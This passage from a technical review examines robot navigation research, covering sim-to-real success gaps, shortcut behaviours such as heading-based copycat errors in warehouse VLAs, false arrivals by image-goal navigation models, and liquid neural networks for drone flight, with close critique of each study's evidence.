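The classical system builds a map from depth measurements, labels the objects on it and heads for the nearest unexplored area until it sees the target. The modular system uses the same map, labels and route planner, but a network trained in simulation chooses where to explore, so it can look for a couch where couches usually are. In the end-to-end system, a single policy maps images to movements. It learned by behaviour cloning from 80,000 human demonstrations in simulation, and some versions were then trained further with reinforcement learning.

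| System | Success on a simulated benchmark | Success in six real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

The fall from 77% to 23% is the paper's best-known result, but the two numbers come from different policies. Before visiting the six homes, the researchers scanned one home and tested four versions of the end-to-end policy in both the scan and the real home, with ten trips each. Each version in the table keeps the changes from the row above.

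| Version of the end-to-end policy | Simulated benchmark | Scan of the home | Real home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 80% | 0% |
| Trained with the robot's camera settings | 71% | 70% | 0% |
| Object labels from a network trained on real photographs | 61% | 60% | 10% |
| No reinforcement learning | 48% | 50% | 30% |

The last version scored 23% across all six homes, down from 48%. The policy that scored 77% on the benchmark failed on every trip in the real home. The paper's summary reports a different drop from either of these.

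Among these four versions, those that did better in the scan tended to do worse in the home. SRCC as Kadian and colleagues define it is about −0.91, but this is a rough estimate because there were only ten trips per version. Gervet and colleagues report a separate SRCC for each policy, based on whether each trip succeeded. They give 0.20 for the original version, but all of its real trips failed, so the correlation is undefined. The 0.20 matches the share of trips that had the same outcome in the scan and the home, so that is probably what they calculated.

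The researchers attribute the end-to-end policy's failure to unfamiliar images. To support this, they tested networks that label the objects in an image. One trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones, on a standard accuracy scale from 0 to 1. The modular system avoids most of this problem because only its labelling network processes the camera's colour images, and that network was trained on real photographs. The network that chooses where to explore receives only a map, which looks much the same for a simulated home as for a real one.

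This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. Noisy depth measurements and imprecise movements may also have hurt the end-to-end policy on the real robot. A more direct check would have been to test an end-to-end policy that received object labels instead of colour images, which the researchers did not do. Reinforcement learning might also have taught the policy to exploit the simulator. Removing reinforcement learning helped in the real home, but only raised the number of successes from one to three out of ten.

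Flaws in the simulator's scans also help explain why the modular system did better on the robot. In simulation, 18.6% of its trips failed, mostly because these flaws made objects hard to recognise or left passages too narrow. Neither problem caused a failure in the real homes. Five of the six failures there came from the depth camera, which misread mirrors and television screens and produced noise that blocked doorways on the map. The benchmark could not have predicted these failures because it used perfect depth measurements. The 81% success rate in simulation also includes 157 trips that reached a suitable object the dataset had not labelled. Without them, the rate would be 67%.

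*Navigating to Objects Specified by Images* (Krantz, 2023) reports a similar rise for another modular system, from 56% on a simulated benchmark to 88% on a robot. But the simulated and real buildings were different, so this was not a paired test.

### When the robot moves differently

Sadek, Bono and colleagues (2021) at Naver Labs Europe, a robotics laboratory in France, found that movement errors can affect a robot's navigation more than image noise does. In *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots*, they tested a robot in a nineteenth-century castle and a modern office, again with the goal given as a point. In simulation, using a scan of the castle, most of the kinds of image noise they added had little effect. Adding errors to the movements lowered performance about as much as moving to the real castle did, and sometimes more. The real robot also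 needed far more movements than the simulated one to cover the same route, partly because of thick carpets.

This seems to conflict with the results from the six homes, but the tasks require different abilities. A robot that is given the direction of its goal mainly needs to avoid obstacles, whereas one looking for a couch has to recognise it. Random noise also poorly imitates the difference between a scan and a real room.

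Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of motion more clearly in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*. Habitat normally moves an agent to its next position instantly. The researchers recorded how their robot responded to commands and added a model of its acceleration, braking and delays to the simulator. They then compared agents trained with and without this model on 20 trips through their building. All the simulated tests in the table used realistic motion.

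| Training | Success in the scan | Success in the real building |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps and turns, instant motion | 10% | 0% |
| Speed commands, instant motion | 25% | 10% |
| Speed commands, realistic motion | 100% | 92.5% |

The agents trained with instant motion already failed in simulation, without real camera images, so motion alone was enough to cause most of their failures. They had learned to do the task but could not do it with a body that responds slowly, so a shortcut was not the cause. The best agent's gap between simulation and the physical robot may be larger than it looks, since the robot only had to stop within a metre of the goal, compared with 20 centimetres in simulation.

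*The Reality Gap in Robotics* describes a way to check a simulator's motion without running a policy. Engineers record the commands from a real trip, replay them in the simulator and average the squared distance between the real and simulated paths. The simulator's images cannot affect the result because the commands are already fixed.

Janny and colleagues also measured which inputs their best agent used. They replaced inputs with data from other scenes and calculated Shapley values, which divide the credit for success among the inputs. Wheel measurements and distances to obstacles mattered most, and colour images contributed much less, so unfamiliar real images should affect such an agent less. An input can still be needed even if it scores low. The robot's laser-based estimate of its position also scored low, but when the researchers replaced it with a camera-based estimate, success over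 14 trips fell from 100% to 42.9%. The agent apparently needed an accurate position for the last few metres.

Sadek and colleagues used saliency maps to study when their agent relied on its camera. The image had much more influence when cardboard boxes blocked the way than when the same boxes stood to one side. This comparison is more informative than a single map because it suggests the agent was responding to the obstruction and not just to the sight of boxes.

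The 2025 agent also used its memory of the current trip. When the researchers erased this memory every three seconds, success fell from 100% to 75%, and the robot got stuck because it had no record of where it had been. Even with its memory intact, it sometimes committed to routes that a person would quickly have recognised as dead ends. It always failed on one trip where the straight line to the goal was much shorter than the walkable route. The researchers attribute this failure to poor long-term planning. The agent may instead have relied too much on the direction of the goal, but they did not run a cue-conflict test that could show which explanation is right.

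### Newer scanned scenes

Many recent simulators use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs and can produce very realistic images from ordinary photographs or video. Researchers use such scenes to train ground robots and drones. In *EmbodiedSplat*, Chhablani, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned policies in phone scans of the places where the robot would work. They report a correlation of 0.87 to 0.97 between simulated and real performance. For robot arms, *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 on picking up objects, using 752 real trials.

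These figures match or exceed the 0.875 that Kadian and colleagues reached after adjusting their simulator, but they don't prove that the gap has narrowed, because the tasks, robots and policies differ. *Wanderland*, which presents a competing method, judges scenes built from video unsuitable for benchmarks because their images and geometry still differ too much from reality. Miao, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Physically Executable 3D Gaussian for Embodied Navigation* that Gaussian splatting does not provide the physics a navigation simulator needs. A scene can therefore look realistic and still have walls that behave wrongly, as they did in Habitat.

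### What a shared layout hides

A paired test can only detect differences between the simulated room and the real one. Suppose engineers scan the corridor with the red crate at its far end and test the corridor robot in both versions. If it reaches the crate every time in both, the test shows no gap. SRCC would not reveal the shortcut either. If several policies all headed for the end of the corridor but some drove better than others, their simulated and real scores could correlate almost perfectly.

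Kadian et al. and Gervet et al. avoided part of this problem by testing policies in places not used for training, where memorized routes were useless. Newer methods often lack this protection because they train the policy in a scan of the building where it will be used.

*GASE* (2026) scanned an indoor bar area and used the scan to fine-tune Uni-NaVid, the model that mostly ignored changes of instruction at the forks in *NavBind*. It then tested the model on finding a microwave, finding a fire extinguisher box, and driving to a wall and turning left.

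| Task | Real success before fine-tuning | Simulated success after | Real success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 75% | 83% | 100% |
| Fire extinguisher box | 0% | 67% | 100% |
| Wall, then left | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The fine-tuning clearly helped the robot find the fire extinguisher box. But training and testing used the same room, starting areas and targets, so a policy that had memorized the routes could have scored just as well. The researchers describe the gap between simulation and reality as minimal, although the scores for the wall task differ by 50 points. They attribute the lower simulated scores to stricter collisions in the simulator.

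Sadek and colleagues checked for memorized routes. For each building, they trained one agent only in a scan of that building, with part of the building left out of training. They then tested the agent in both the part used for training and the part left out.

| Building and part | Success in the scan | Success in the real building |
|---|---|---|
| Castle, part used in training | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
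| Castle, part left out | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Office, part used in training | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Office, part left out | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The agent seemed to depend on familiar places only on the real robot in the castle, and only in simulation in the office. Each group had only three to eight trips, so either pattern could be chance. Agents that had first trained in 72 other buildings did better on the robot, failing only one of 21 real trips, in the part of the castle left out of the training.

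## Ground robots that followed a familiar route instead of the goal

Testing a robot in an unfamiliar building rules out memorized routes, but a policy can still rely on habits such as going straight, continuing a turn, or stopping at the first doorway that looks right. To detect these habits, researchers need trials in which the robot could reasonably go several ways and only the goal determines which is correct. Several teams have run such trials with wheeled and legged robots, and two of them also changed the training data to break the habit.

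### Good driving without attention to the instruction

CAST, a method from Glossop, Chen and colleagues, adds invented alternatives to existing robot recordings. The researchers tested it on a small wheeled robot with one forward-facing camera in office hallways, a kitchen and common area, and a public park. They gave the robot 27 instructions, five times each. Some were to reach an object, such as an orange chair. Others were to move continuously, such as by following a glass wall, or to go to a relative position, such as the left of a pole. Including tests of the other systems they compared, they ran more than 600 trials.

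The researchers mainly compared two VLAs with the same design. The standard VLA learned from the GNM collection, which contains indoor and outdoor recordings from several kinds of robot. These recordings had no instructions, so the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial image-and-text model, to write instructions matching what each robot had done. The second VLA, CounterfactualVLA, also learned from examples of what the robot could have done instead.

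| Type of instruction | Standard VLA | CounterfactualVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Reach an object | 7 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| Keep moving along or between things | 2 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Go to a relative position | 14 of 45 | 17 of 45 |
| Total | 23 of 135 | 68 of 135 |

These totals, 17% and 50%, are sums of the paper's results for each instruction. The gain is larger than the 27% and rough doubling that the paper's text reports.

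The researchers write that the standard VLA navigated well but largely ignored language and fell back on generic movements. Its training data probably encouraged this. In *VLD*, a study of robots that navigate to a photographed goal, Milikic, Patel and Frey (2025) note that GNM and similar datasets are strongly biased towards walking straight. Instructions add little on straight stretches.

The results for individual instructions complicate this account. Ten of the standard VLA's 23 successes involved one pillar. It passed on the correct side in all five trials that asked for left and all five that asked for right, which a policy that ignored the words could not have done from the same starting position. CounterfactualVLA succeeded at the pillar only once in each direction. With a chair and a pole, however, the standard VLA succeeded in only 2 of 20 left-or-right trials. A policy that ignored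 the words but always passed cleanly on one side would have succeeded in half of them, so the standard VLA probably had other faults too. Its behaviour suggests that it mostly ignored language, but the cue it followed instead has not been established.

### How counterfactual labels are made

CAST creates the additional examples in four steps:

1. A program cuts each recording wherever the robot's heading changes quickly. It labels each piece with one of six commands: turn left, turn right, adjust left, adjust right, go forward or stop.
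2. The researchers train a small policy to carry out these commands. The commands come directly from the recorded movements, so this policy has a strong incentive to obey them.
3. At each cut, Gemini receives the picture and the original instruction. It proposes a different instruction that would make sense there, with the matching command. If the robot turned right into a hallway, the new instruction might be to go left to a door.
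4. The small policy generates the next eight movements for that command. The picture, the new instruction and the new movements become a training example.

Each new example forms a counterfactual pair with the original. Glossop and colleagues show that reading the instruction becomes more valuable as the commands paired with the same picture become more varied, provided that each instruction implies only one command. For example, if four commands are equally common at a junction, the instruction provides at least two bits of information.

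Eleven people checked 440 of the labels and judged about 70% of the counterfactual ones correct, compared with 60% of those describing what the robots actually did. Some of the counterfactual movements would have caused a collision. Despite these flaws, the extra examples apparently mattered more than the pretrained model. A simpler network trained on the same augmented data succeeded in 44 of 135 trials, nearly twice as many as the standard VLA.

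CAST adds new movements but no new images. If the robot went right, no recording shows what it would have seen a few seconds after going left. CounterfactualVLA did much worse when a person walked in front of the robot, often avoiding the person and then failing to return to its task. The researchers suspect either the missing images or the policy's slow reactions, since it ran only four times a second.

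The trials with a person were part of a lighting test. The researchers gave CounterfactualVLA six of the instructions in a hallway with windows, in the morning and at night.

| Time of day | Success, clear hallway | Success, person walking past |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 63% | 37% |
| Night | 63% | 43% |

The identical results in the clear hallway give no sign that the policy depended on daylight. But each figure has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a difference of 20 points. The test is also weak evidence about lighting as a shortcut to a destination, because the light would have to predict the goal during training, and nothing suggests that it did in these recordings.

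### An aisle chosen from the robot's heading

Vierling and colleagues went further and identified the cue that misled their policy. The policy, InfraVLA, extends a pretrained navigation VLA with images from cameras fixed to a building. A robot had to cross a simulated warehouse from one end to the other, driving through one of two aisles, across an open area in the middle, and then through one of two more aisles. Forklifts blocked up to two of the four aisles near the far end, where four ceiling cameras showed them well before the robot's own camera did.

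The training data consisted of counterfactual pairs of runs. For each pair, a route planner drove the robot twice from the same start to the same goal, with the forklifts in different places. The robot's view was the same in both runs until the routes split. Moments around the split made up about 10% of the recordings, and the researchers raised that share to 47% in training. They then tested the policy on 72 new combinations of start, goal and blocked aisles.

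| Training | Reached the goal | Took the shortest route |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling cameras | 73.6% | 55.6% |
| Ceiling cameras, splits not upsampled | 76.4% | 51.4% |
| Ceiling cameras, splits upsampled | 77.8% | 44.4% |
| The same, plus more training on splits | 75.0% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus training with six recovery runs | 100% | 91.7% |

Even with upsampling, the policy with ceiling cameras took the shortest route less often than the one without them. Typically, the robot left its first aisle, entered the middle area, and crossed to the other side even though the aisle straight ahead was free.

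The researchers traced this to the planner, which always chose the same path for the same situation. Every crossing in the demonstrations therefore began with the same slight turn at the same spot. The policy learned to treat a slight turn there as a sign that the robot was about to cross, so if the robot happened to turn a little at that spot, the policy continued the turn. This is a form of copycat behaviour, in which a policy bases its next action on what it is already doing.

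To confirm the explanation, Vierling and colleagues gave the policy the robot's own view from one run in a pair and the ceiling views from the other. The robot's view might then show the beginning of a crossing while the ceiling views showed an open aisle ahead. The policy's predictions followed the heading in the robot's view.

This is a fairly clean cue-conflict test, since the two views in each pair come from the same spot and should differ in little except heading. It therefore shows the shortcut by changing the cue. However, the test was open-loop, and the researchers do not report how many pairs they tried or how often the predictions followed the heading.

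The shortcut survived the counterfactual pairs, which make the extra input necessary only while the robot's own view is the same in both runs. Once one of the robots begins to turn, its view alone reveals the answer. The upsampled frames ran from 16 recorded frames before the detected split to 8 after it, and the program only detected a split once the robots were more than 75 centimetres apart. Many of the upsampled frames therefore probably showed the turn, so upsampling them may even have strengthened the shortcut.

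A second task in the same warehouse supports this reading. Four objects stood in four aisles, visible only to the ceiling cameras, and the robot had to drive to the one named in the instruction. It always started from the same position, so it had to choose an aisle before any turn could reveal the choice. Without upsampling, the policy reached the right object in 36% of 50 trials, little better than the 25% expected from choosing at random. Upsampling the splits from 5.7% to half of the training examples was enough to make it succeed every time.

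### Six recovery runs

To remove the heading shortcut, the researchers collected recovery data from the policy's own mistakes. They started the simulated robot near a split and let the policy drive until it was more than half a metre from the demonstrated path. The planner then took over from a random moment in the drift and steered the robot back, and only this return drive went into the training data.

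In these examples, the robot might point towards a crossing when it should go straight on, so its heading no longer predicts the route. Half of the additional training used recovery data and half used the splits. Six recovery runs were enough to raise success to 100% and the share of shortest routes to 91.7%. With 24 runs, the share of shortest routes rose to 95.8%. The same amount of additional training on the splits alone did not produce this improvement, so longer training alone does not explain it.

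Recovery training also worked for unfamiliar arrangements of forklifts. In a separate experiment, the researchers left two of the nine blocking patterns out of the training data. Success on those two patterns rose from 33.3% to 88.9% after recovery training on 30 runs from the other patterns.

Each figure comes from a single training run, so the differences among the first four rows of the table may be chance, though the jump in the last row is much larger. Recovery data also improves steering in general. In the task with named objects, it left the success rate at 100% but increased the robot's average shelf clearance from 0.71 to 1.27 metres. Repeating the image swap after recovery training would have shown more directly whether the policy had stopped using its heading, but the researchers do not report doing so.

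### What a robot does when it cannot know

Vierling and colleagues also trained a version of InfraVLA for Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. The robot had to walk to a plant, a fire extinguisher or a traffic cone in a laboratory with two fixed cameras. At the start, its own camera showed none of these objects. A person steered the robot through 75 demonstrations, which lasted less than ten minutes in total.

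In eight new arrangements, InfraVLA reached the named object in 20 of 24 trials. A baseline without the fixed cameras succeeded in 7 of 24, about the same as picking one of three objects at random. It turned right in most trials and walked straight ahead in five, largely regardless of the instruction.

The baseline had no cameras, and the objects' names did not reveal where they were because the objects moved between arrangements. The policy turned right by default when its input did not determine the answer. The researchers do not explain why it went right, though a slight imbalance in the demonstrations could be enough. This failure looks like the standard VLA's, but the VLA had useful evidence that it ignored. The image swap could show this because it tested a policy with cameras.

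InfraVLA reached the plant in all eight trials and the cone in seven, but the fire extinguisher in only five. When it missed the extinguisher, it ended up at the cone. The two objects were deliberately the same colour, and from above the extinguisher was just a red disc. They stood on different sides, with both outside the robot's forward view, in only seven of the 25 training arrangements, so the policy had few examples in which it needed to tell them apart.

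Recovery training worked very well in the warehouse, but the team did not use it on Spot, their physical robot. Spot made too few mistakes in the small laboratory, mostly wrong choices at the start, and recovery data collected from staged starting points made performance worse.

### Mistaking one doorway for another

A robot can also head for the wrong place because that place looks like the right one. In *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026) tested five models that navigate by images: GNM, ViNT, NoMaD, NaviBridger and CrossFormer. They ran the models on Spot and a tracked robot called Bunker in a corridor, on stairs, and through an office, a set of doorways and a snowy car park. None of the models had trained in these places.

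For each route, a person first drove the robot to the goal while it recorded pictures at regular intervals. The pictures served as a simple map. During a trial, the model estimates how far the current view is from each stored picture, takes the closest as the robot's position and steers toward the next. It signals arrival when it estimates that the robot has reached the last picture. If two places look alike, the model can lose track of the robot's position or signal arrival too early.

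The doorway route was designed to provoke this failure. The robot had to leave through one door, pass two other open doors, and enter the third door on the left, about 20 metres along the route. The third door had the most distinctive features. Spot's built-in controller prevented collisions, so the main difficulty was choosing the right door.

| Model | Third door: declared arrival | Third door: average distance left | Snow: declared arrival | Snow: average distance left |
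|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 2 of 3 | 0.9 m | 3 of 3 | 1.1 m |
| ViNT | 2 of 5 | 3.1 m | 3 of 3 | 10.0 m |
| NoMaD | 5 of 5 | 8.0 m | 3 of 3 | 10.8 m |
| NaviBridger | 3 of 5 | 11.2 m | 3 of 3 | 4.8 m |
| CrossFormer | 5 of 5 | 10.6 m | not tested | not tested |

NoMaD and CrossFormer signalled arrival in every trial, although they were on average at least 8 metres from the goal. In a later doorway test in *VISTA* (2026), which presents a competing model, ViNT headed for the second door instead of the third in four of five trials. Repeatedly choosing the same wrong door is better evidence of confusion than a low success rate, because a robot that was just lost would presumably fail in more varied ways.

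Guerrier and colleagues suggest that most of the models recognise a doorway but cannot tell similar doorways apart, and that the image encoder matters more than the complexity of the rest of the network. *VISTA* reaches a similar conclusion, based on a model with a stronger image encoder. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is only behavioural, because nobody swapped the features of two doors to see whether the robot followed the swapped features.

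Similar-looking places may be only one reason for false arrivals. On the stairs, which included two identical-looking staircases, GNM, ViNT and NoMaD stayed close to the route and recognised the goal in all nine trials. But in the snow, where the researchers expected less visual repetition, ViNT and NoMaD declared arrival about halfway along a 19-metre route. Poor distance estimates in unfamiliar scenery could also cause false arrivals.

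### Sun flare and the trouble with success rates

Guerrier and colleagues added artificial sun flare to the stored pictures of the corridor to test the effect of difficult light. In a separate condition, they added motion blur to the stored pictures. They left the live camera images unaltered in both conditions. They tested only GNM and ViNT, the two models that had completed the corridor without collisions.

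The two models recognised the goal in 8 of the 12 trials with flare or blur, and in all 6 trials with unaltered pictures. They still drove well, ending on average 0.2 to 0.6 metres from the goal, so the mismatch mainly affected their recognition of it. But the corridor was a straight line less than 4 metres long with no wrong destination to choose, so the test cannot show whether light would send the models to the wrong place.

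Earlier studies of these models mostly reported success rates, defined either as the fraction of the route completed or as closeness to a stored picture. Either definition can hide the faults described here. In the doorway test, ViNT ended on average 3.1 metres short on a 20-metre route. That counts as about 85% of the route completed, even if the robot was at the wrong door. In the corridor, NoMaD ended on average 0.56 metres from the goal, which a one-metre threshold would count as success, but it collided in all three trials.

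Guerrier and colleagues therefore recorded collisions, declared arrivals and remaining distance separately. They measured the remaining distance along the route, which matters on the office loop, where a robot that stops soon after starting may be close to the goal in a straight line. A collision ended the trial, so a model that hit something just before the goal could not go on to recognise it. NoMaD's failure to declare arrival in the corridor may be a result of its collisions rather than a separate fault.

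### Stopping at a near match

Milikic and colleagues describe a similar failure in simulated homes. In their system, one network compares the robot's current view with a picture of the goal and estimates how many steps apart they are. A separate policy chooses the movements, and it receives no information about the goal except this estimate. The distance network learned from about 3,000 hours of video, in which frames that share visible features tend to be close together. Visual similarity therefore predicts distance well in training, but it can mislead the robot in a building with two similar rooms.

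In two sets of scanned buildings, HM3D and Gibson, the researchers classed 28% and 29% of failed trips as near matches. In these, the robot typically stopped at a view that resembled the goal picture but was somewhere else. Overall success rates were 58.7% and 76.2%, so near matches made up roughly 12% and 7% of all trips. In some near matches, the robot had found the right object and failed only because it saw the object from another side, while the benchmark required it to reach the spot where the goal picture was taken.

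Most of the other failures were time-outs. The researchers say the robot often got stuck exploring areas that looked like the right one, and they suggest giving it a memory of places it has already visited. This could keep it from searching the same room repeatedly, but would not by itself correct a false match.

On a physical wheeled robot, the system reached its goal in 22 of 25 trials, while a competing policy, FGPrompt-EF, reached it in 15. FGPrompt-EF had done better in simulation. On one route it failed all five trials, often stopping far from the goal with nothing from the goal picture in view, so those stops can't be near matches of the same kind. The researchers suspect differences between simulated and real images or a fault in how the policy decides to stop. They do not break down their own system's three failures by cause.

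### Routes travelled in one direction

In *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a possible shortcut that they could not isolate. Their simulated robot received pictures from a tour of the building, always in the same order, and an instruction such as "Move to the fridge." Three of the ten destinations required it to travel in the opposite direction to the tour. The robot reached these in 43 of 120 trials (36%), compared with 197 of 281 (70%) for the other seven.

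The policy may have learned to travel in the direction of the tour. But the three routes also differed from the others in length, obstacles and doorways, and the route with the lowest success rate, to the garage, was not one of the three. Chen and colleagues conclude that they cannot separate the effect of direction from that of the route. Reversing the order of the pictures while keeping the start and destination fixed would test this more directly.

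They also varied the starting place in a two-storey house. The robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials when it started in the area used for training and in none of 20 when it started at new places in the kitchen. This difference doesn't establish the cause either. The policy may have relied on a familiar route, misread the tour or lacked the movements needed to get out of the kitchen.

The same benchmark tests this more clearly in tasks where the robot reaches for or places objects. With new layouts and new instructions, the policy made clear progress towards the right target in 41.6% of trials. The figure fell to 16.1% when the layout was familiar but the instruction named a different target than in training, and in 70% of these trials the robot went for the wrong target.

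### Limits of the remedies

In one of these tasks, the robot had to reach for one of two books, and the requested book was always on the same side in training. Chen and colleagues lengthened the demonstrations so that each began at a point equally far from both books. In 69 trials with changed instructions, the robot went for the wrong book 43.5% of the time, down from 79.7%, but it completed the task in 10.1% of trials both before and after. The longer demonstrations also gave the policy more training data, so the improvement may not come entirely from the new starting point.

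Gerigk and colleagues argue that more data reduces shortcuts only if it adds the relevant variation, and the ground-robot experiments support this. Six recovery runs contradicted the planner's slight turn, which thousands more ordinary warehouse runs would probably have repeated. As with the remedy for wall colour, the engineers have to suspect what the policy is relying on, but collecting recovery data from the policy's own mistakes makes this easier because the policy leads the robot into the situations that cause trouble.

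Some remedies require no retraining. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) proposes running a VLA alongside a policy that receives no instruction, and combining their outputs to give the instruction more influence. This could help a robot that ignores its instructions. But Zhang and colleagues, who found robot arms that reached for the place where a named object used to be, point out that an instruction can help the policy find the object in the picture but can also trigger a familiar movement directly. Because strengthening the instruction as a whole may strengthen both effects, they propose amplifying the first and suppressing the second. If the corridor robot had learned to associate the word "crate" with the end of the corridor, giving the word more influence could make the robot drive past the side room even more reliably.

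## Drones flown in new scenery and new light

In drone experiments, researchers have kept the task almost the same while changing nearly all of the surroundings. When a ground robot enters a new building, its route usually changes too. In the best-known drone study, *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) trained drones to fly to an object in a wood, then tested them on a lawn and a patio in the city. They concluded that only liquid neural networks coped well with such changes.

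### Flying to a red chair

The drone, a quadrotor, starts about 10 metres from a red camping chair, which is somewhere in its camera's view. The camera images are its only input. To succeed, it must come within 2 metres of the chair and keep it in the centre of the picture for 10 seconds. It fails if it loses sight of the chair for good or takes more than 30 seconds.

The networks learned by behaviour cloning from a human pilot's flights to five targets in one wood. The recordings covered summer, autumn and winter, so the networks had already seen the seasons change. The researchers randomly altered the brightness, contrast and colour saturation of the images. They also made artificial sequences by cropping a photograph more and more tightly around a target, as if the drone were turning towards it and approaching. Much like recovery data, these sequences showed how to bring a target from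 the edge of the picture back to the centre.

The researchers compared six policies. All used the same design of image-processing network, followed by one of six networks that combine information over time:

- The LSTM, a widely used design, has learned gates that control what it stores and forgets.
- The TCN applies the same filters along a sequence of images.
- In the ODE-RNN and GRU-ODE, the memory changes continuously between images, following a learned equation.
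- The NCP and CfC are liquid networks.

Each network flew a drone 40 times in each of four places. In the Training Woods, the chair stood roughly where it had stood in training. In the Alternative Woods, it stood nearby against a different background. The Urban Lawn had buildings and reflective metal structures behind it. The Urban Patio was paved with brick and contained other chairs, some of them red. The table gives the number of successful flights out of 40.

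| Network | Training Woods | Alternative Woods | Urban Lawn | Urban Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 33 | 37 | 25 | 11 |
| GRU-ODE | 20 | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| ODE-RNN | 25 | 33 | 7 | 10 |
| TCN | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NCP (liquid) | 40 | 38 | 23 | 21 |
| CfC (liquid) | 34 | 38 | 36 | 27 |

The CfC was clearly the best outside the woods, and it also did well when the researchers changed the task. Starting from 20 metres, twice the training distance, it succeeded in 9 of 10 flights, compared with 5 for the NCP, 1 for the ODE-RNN and none for the others. From 30 metres, the CfC succeeded twice and the NCP once. Turning the chair by 90 degrees on the lawn halved the LSTM's success rate but lowered the CfC's by only about a tenth. Covering part of the chair with a black curtain lowered the CfC's success rate more, by about 30%, but did not lower the NCP's. In a longer test, in which the drone had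 to visit three chairs in turn with decoys nearby, the CfC completed 14 of 20 runs and the LSTM 6.

### How a liquid network works

An LSTM updates its memory once per image and takes no account of how much time has passed. In a liquid network, each memory value changes continuously, and the input affects how fast it changes. Write x for one memory value, I for the input, τ for a fixed time constant, A for a learned constant and f for a learned function that is never negative:

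dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)] x + f(x, I) A

1. When f is zero, x fades towards zero. The time constant τ sets how long this takes.
2. When the input raises f, the last term pulls x towards A.
3. Because f also appears in the brackets, the same input makes x respond faster. The time constant is now 1/(1/τ + f).

For example, if τ is 1 second and f rises from 0 to 1 s⁻¹, the time constant falls to half a second and x moves toward A/2. The network is called "liquid" because its time constant changes in this way.

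The NCP arranges such units in four sparsely connected layers, inspired by the nervous system of a small worm. It needs a numerical solver to follow the equation. The CfC avoids the solver by using an approximate formula:

x(t) = σ(−f t) g + [1 − σ(−f t)] h

Here g and h are two candidate memory values that the network computes from its input, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The new memory blends the two candidates in proportions that depend on the input and the elapsed time t.

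Nothing in these equations distinguishes a chair from a tree. Chahine and colleagues argue that liquid networks belong to a class of models that can represent cause and effect, and that training therefore directs them to the task instead of its surroundings. They also think the liquid part improves the image filters, because the two are trained together. This may be right, but only experiments can show whether training has these effects.

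### Did the other networks use the background?

Chahine and colleagues infer that liquid networks learned to ignore irrelevant features such as the background. They suggest that the LSTM failed because it responded to a distraction, or because its memory network poorly used the features its image network had detected.

The flights do not show that any network used the background to find the chair. The LSTM and the ODE-RNN did better in the Alternative Woods than in the Training Woods, although the chair had moved. A policy that had learned to fly to a familiar spot would have missed the chair. The networks may still have depended on woodland in a more general way, for example by detecting something red against green and brown.

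The patio introduced both decoy chairs and a new background, so either could explain the LSTM's 29 failures. It would help to know the share of flights that headed for another red chair, which Gerigk and colleagues would call the shortcut rate. But even a high rate would indicate reliance on colour, not on scenery. To test for reliance on place, the researchers could remove the chair from the Training Woods and see whether the drone still flies to the chair's old position.

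The evidence about light is also indirect, because sunlight, wind and scenery varied together in the flights. In an open-loop test, the researchers altered the brightness, contrast, saturation and noise of recorded images and measured how far each network's predicted path shifted. The CfC's path shifted least, but the LSTM was also among the steadier networks and still did poorly on the patio. Steadiness under artificial image changes evidently does not guarantee good flying in a new place. The saliency maps highlighted the chair more clearly for the liquid networks, but the maps also highlighted it in some flights where the LSTM missed the chair.

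The claim that robustness was "exclusive" to liquid networks is too strong for the study's own results. On the lawn, the LSTM succeeded in 25 flights and the NCP, a liquid network, in 23. The difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that every liquid network does better than every other kind.

### Training in a reconstructed room

The same laboratory tested the idea again with simulated training. In *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2024) reconstructed an indoor flight room from 430 phone photos and added red and blue balls. The drone had to approach a ball, hover in front of it, and turn left if the ball was red or right if it was blue. Each training run began with the ball near the edge of the camera image, so the demonstrations included recovery data.

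The researchers trained three CfCs on images recorded at different rates. They also trained an LSTM whose memory network had about 25 times as many parameters. The physical drone processed about 2.6 images per second. In the real-world tests, coloured cardboard discs replaced the balls.

| Network and training rate | Simulated room, first ball | Real room | Real lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CfC, varying from 1 to 10 images per second | 96 of 100 | 30 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
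| CfC, 3 images per second | 79 of 100 | 22 of 40 | not tested |
| CfC, 9 images per second | 64 of 100 | 22 of 40 | not tested |
| LSTM, 3 images per second | 72 of 100 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The liquid networks did much better than the LSTM on the real drone. The LSTM had no successes on the lawn, but that is weak evidence about the effect of scenery because it had already failed in the real version of its training room. The best CfC's drop from 30 successes to 20 is better evidence, though the sunlight on the lawn was new as well as the scenery.

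In the real room, the CfC trained at 3 images per second succeeded in 17 of 20 flights to blue discs but only 5 of 20 to red ones. A habit of turning right would produce this pattern, and the researchers list wrong turns among the most common failures. But the network may have been worse at recognising red, so its behaviour only suggests a shortcut.

Two further simulated tests weaken the case for liquid networks. In one, Quach and colleagues trained the networks on plain computer graphics and tested them in the realistic reconstruction, with the same task and simulated physics. The CfC with varying rates, which had done best when trained on the realistic images, succeeded with the first ball in only 3 of 100 runs, compared with 6 for the LSTM. If liquid networks reliably ignored irrelevant appearance, this change should have mattered much less.

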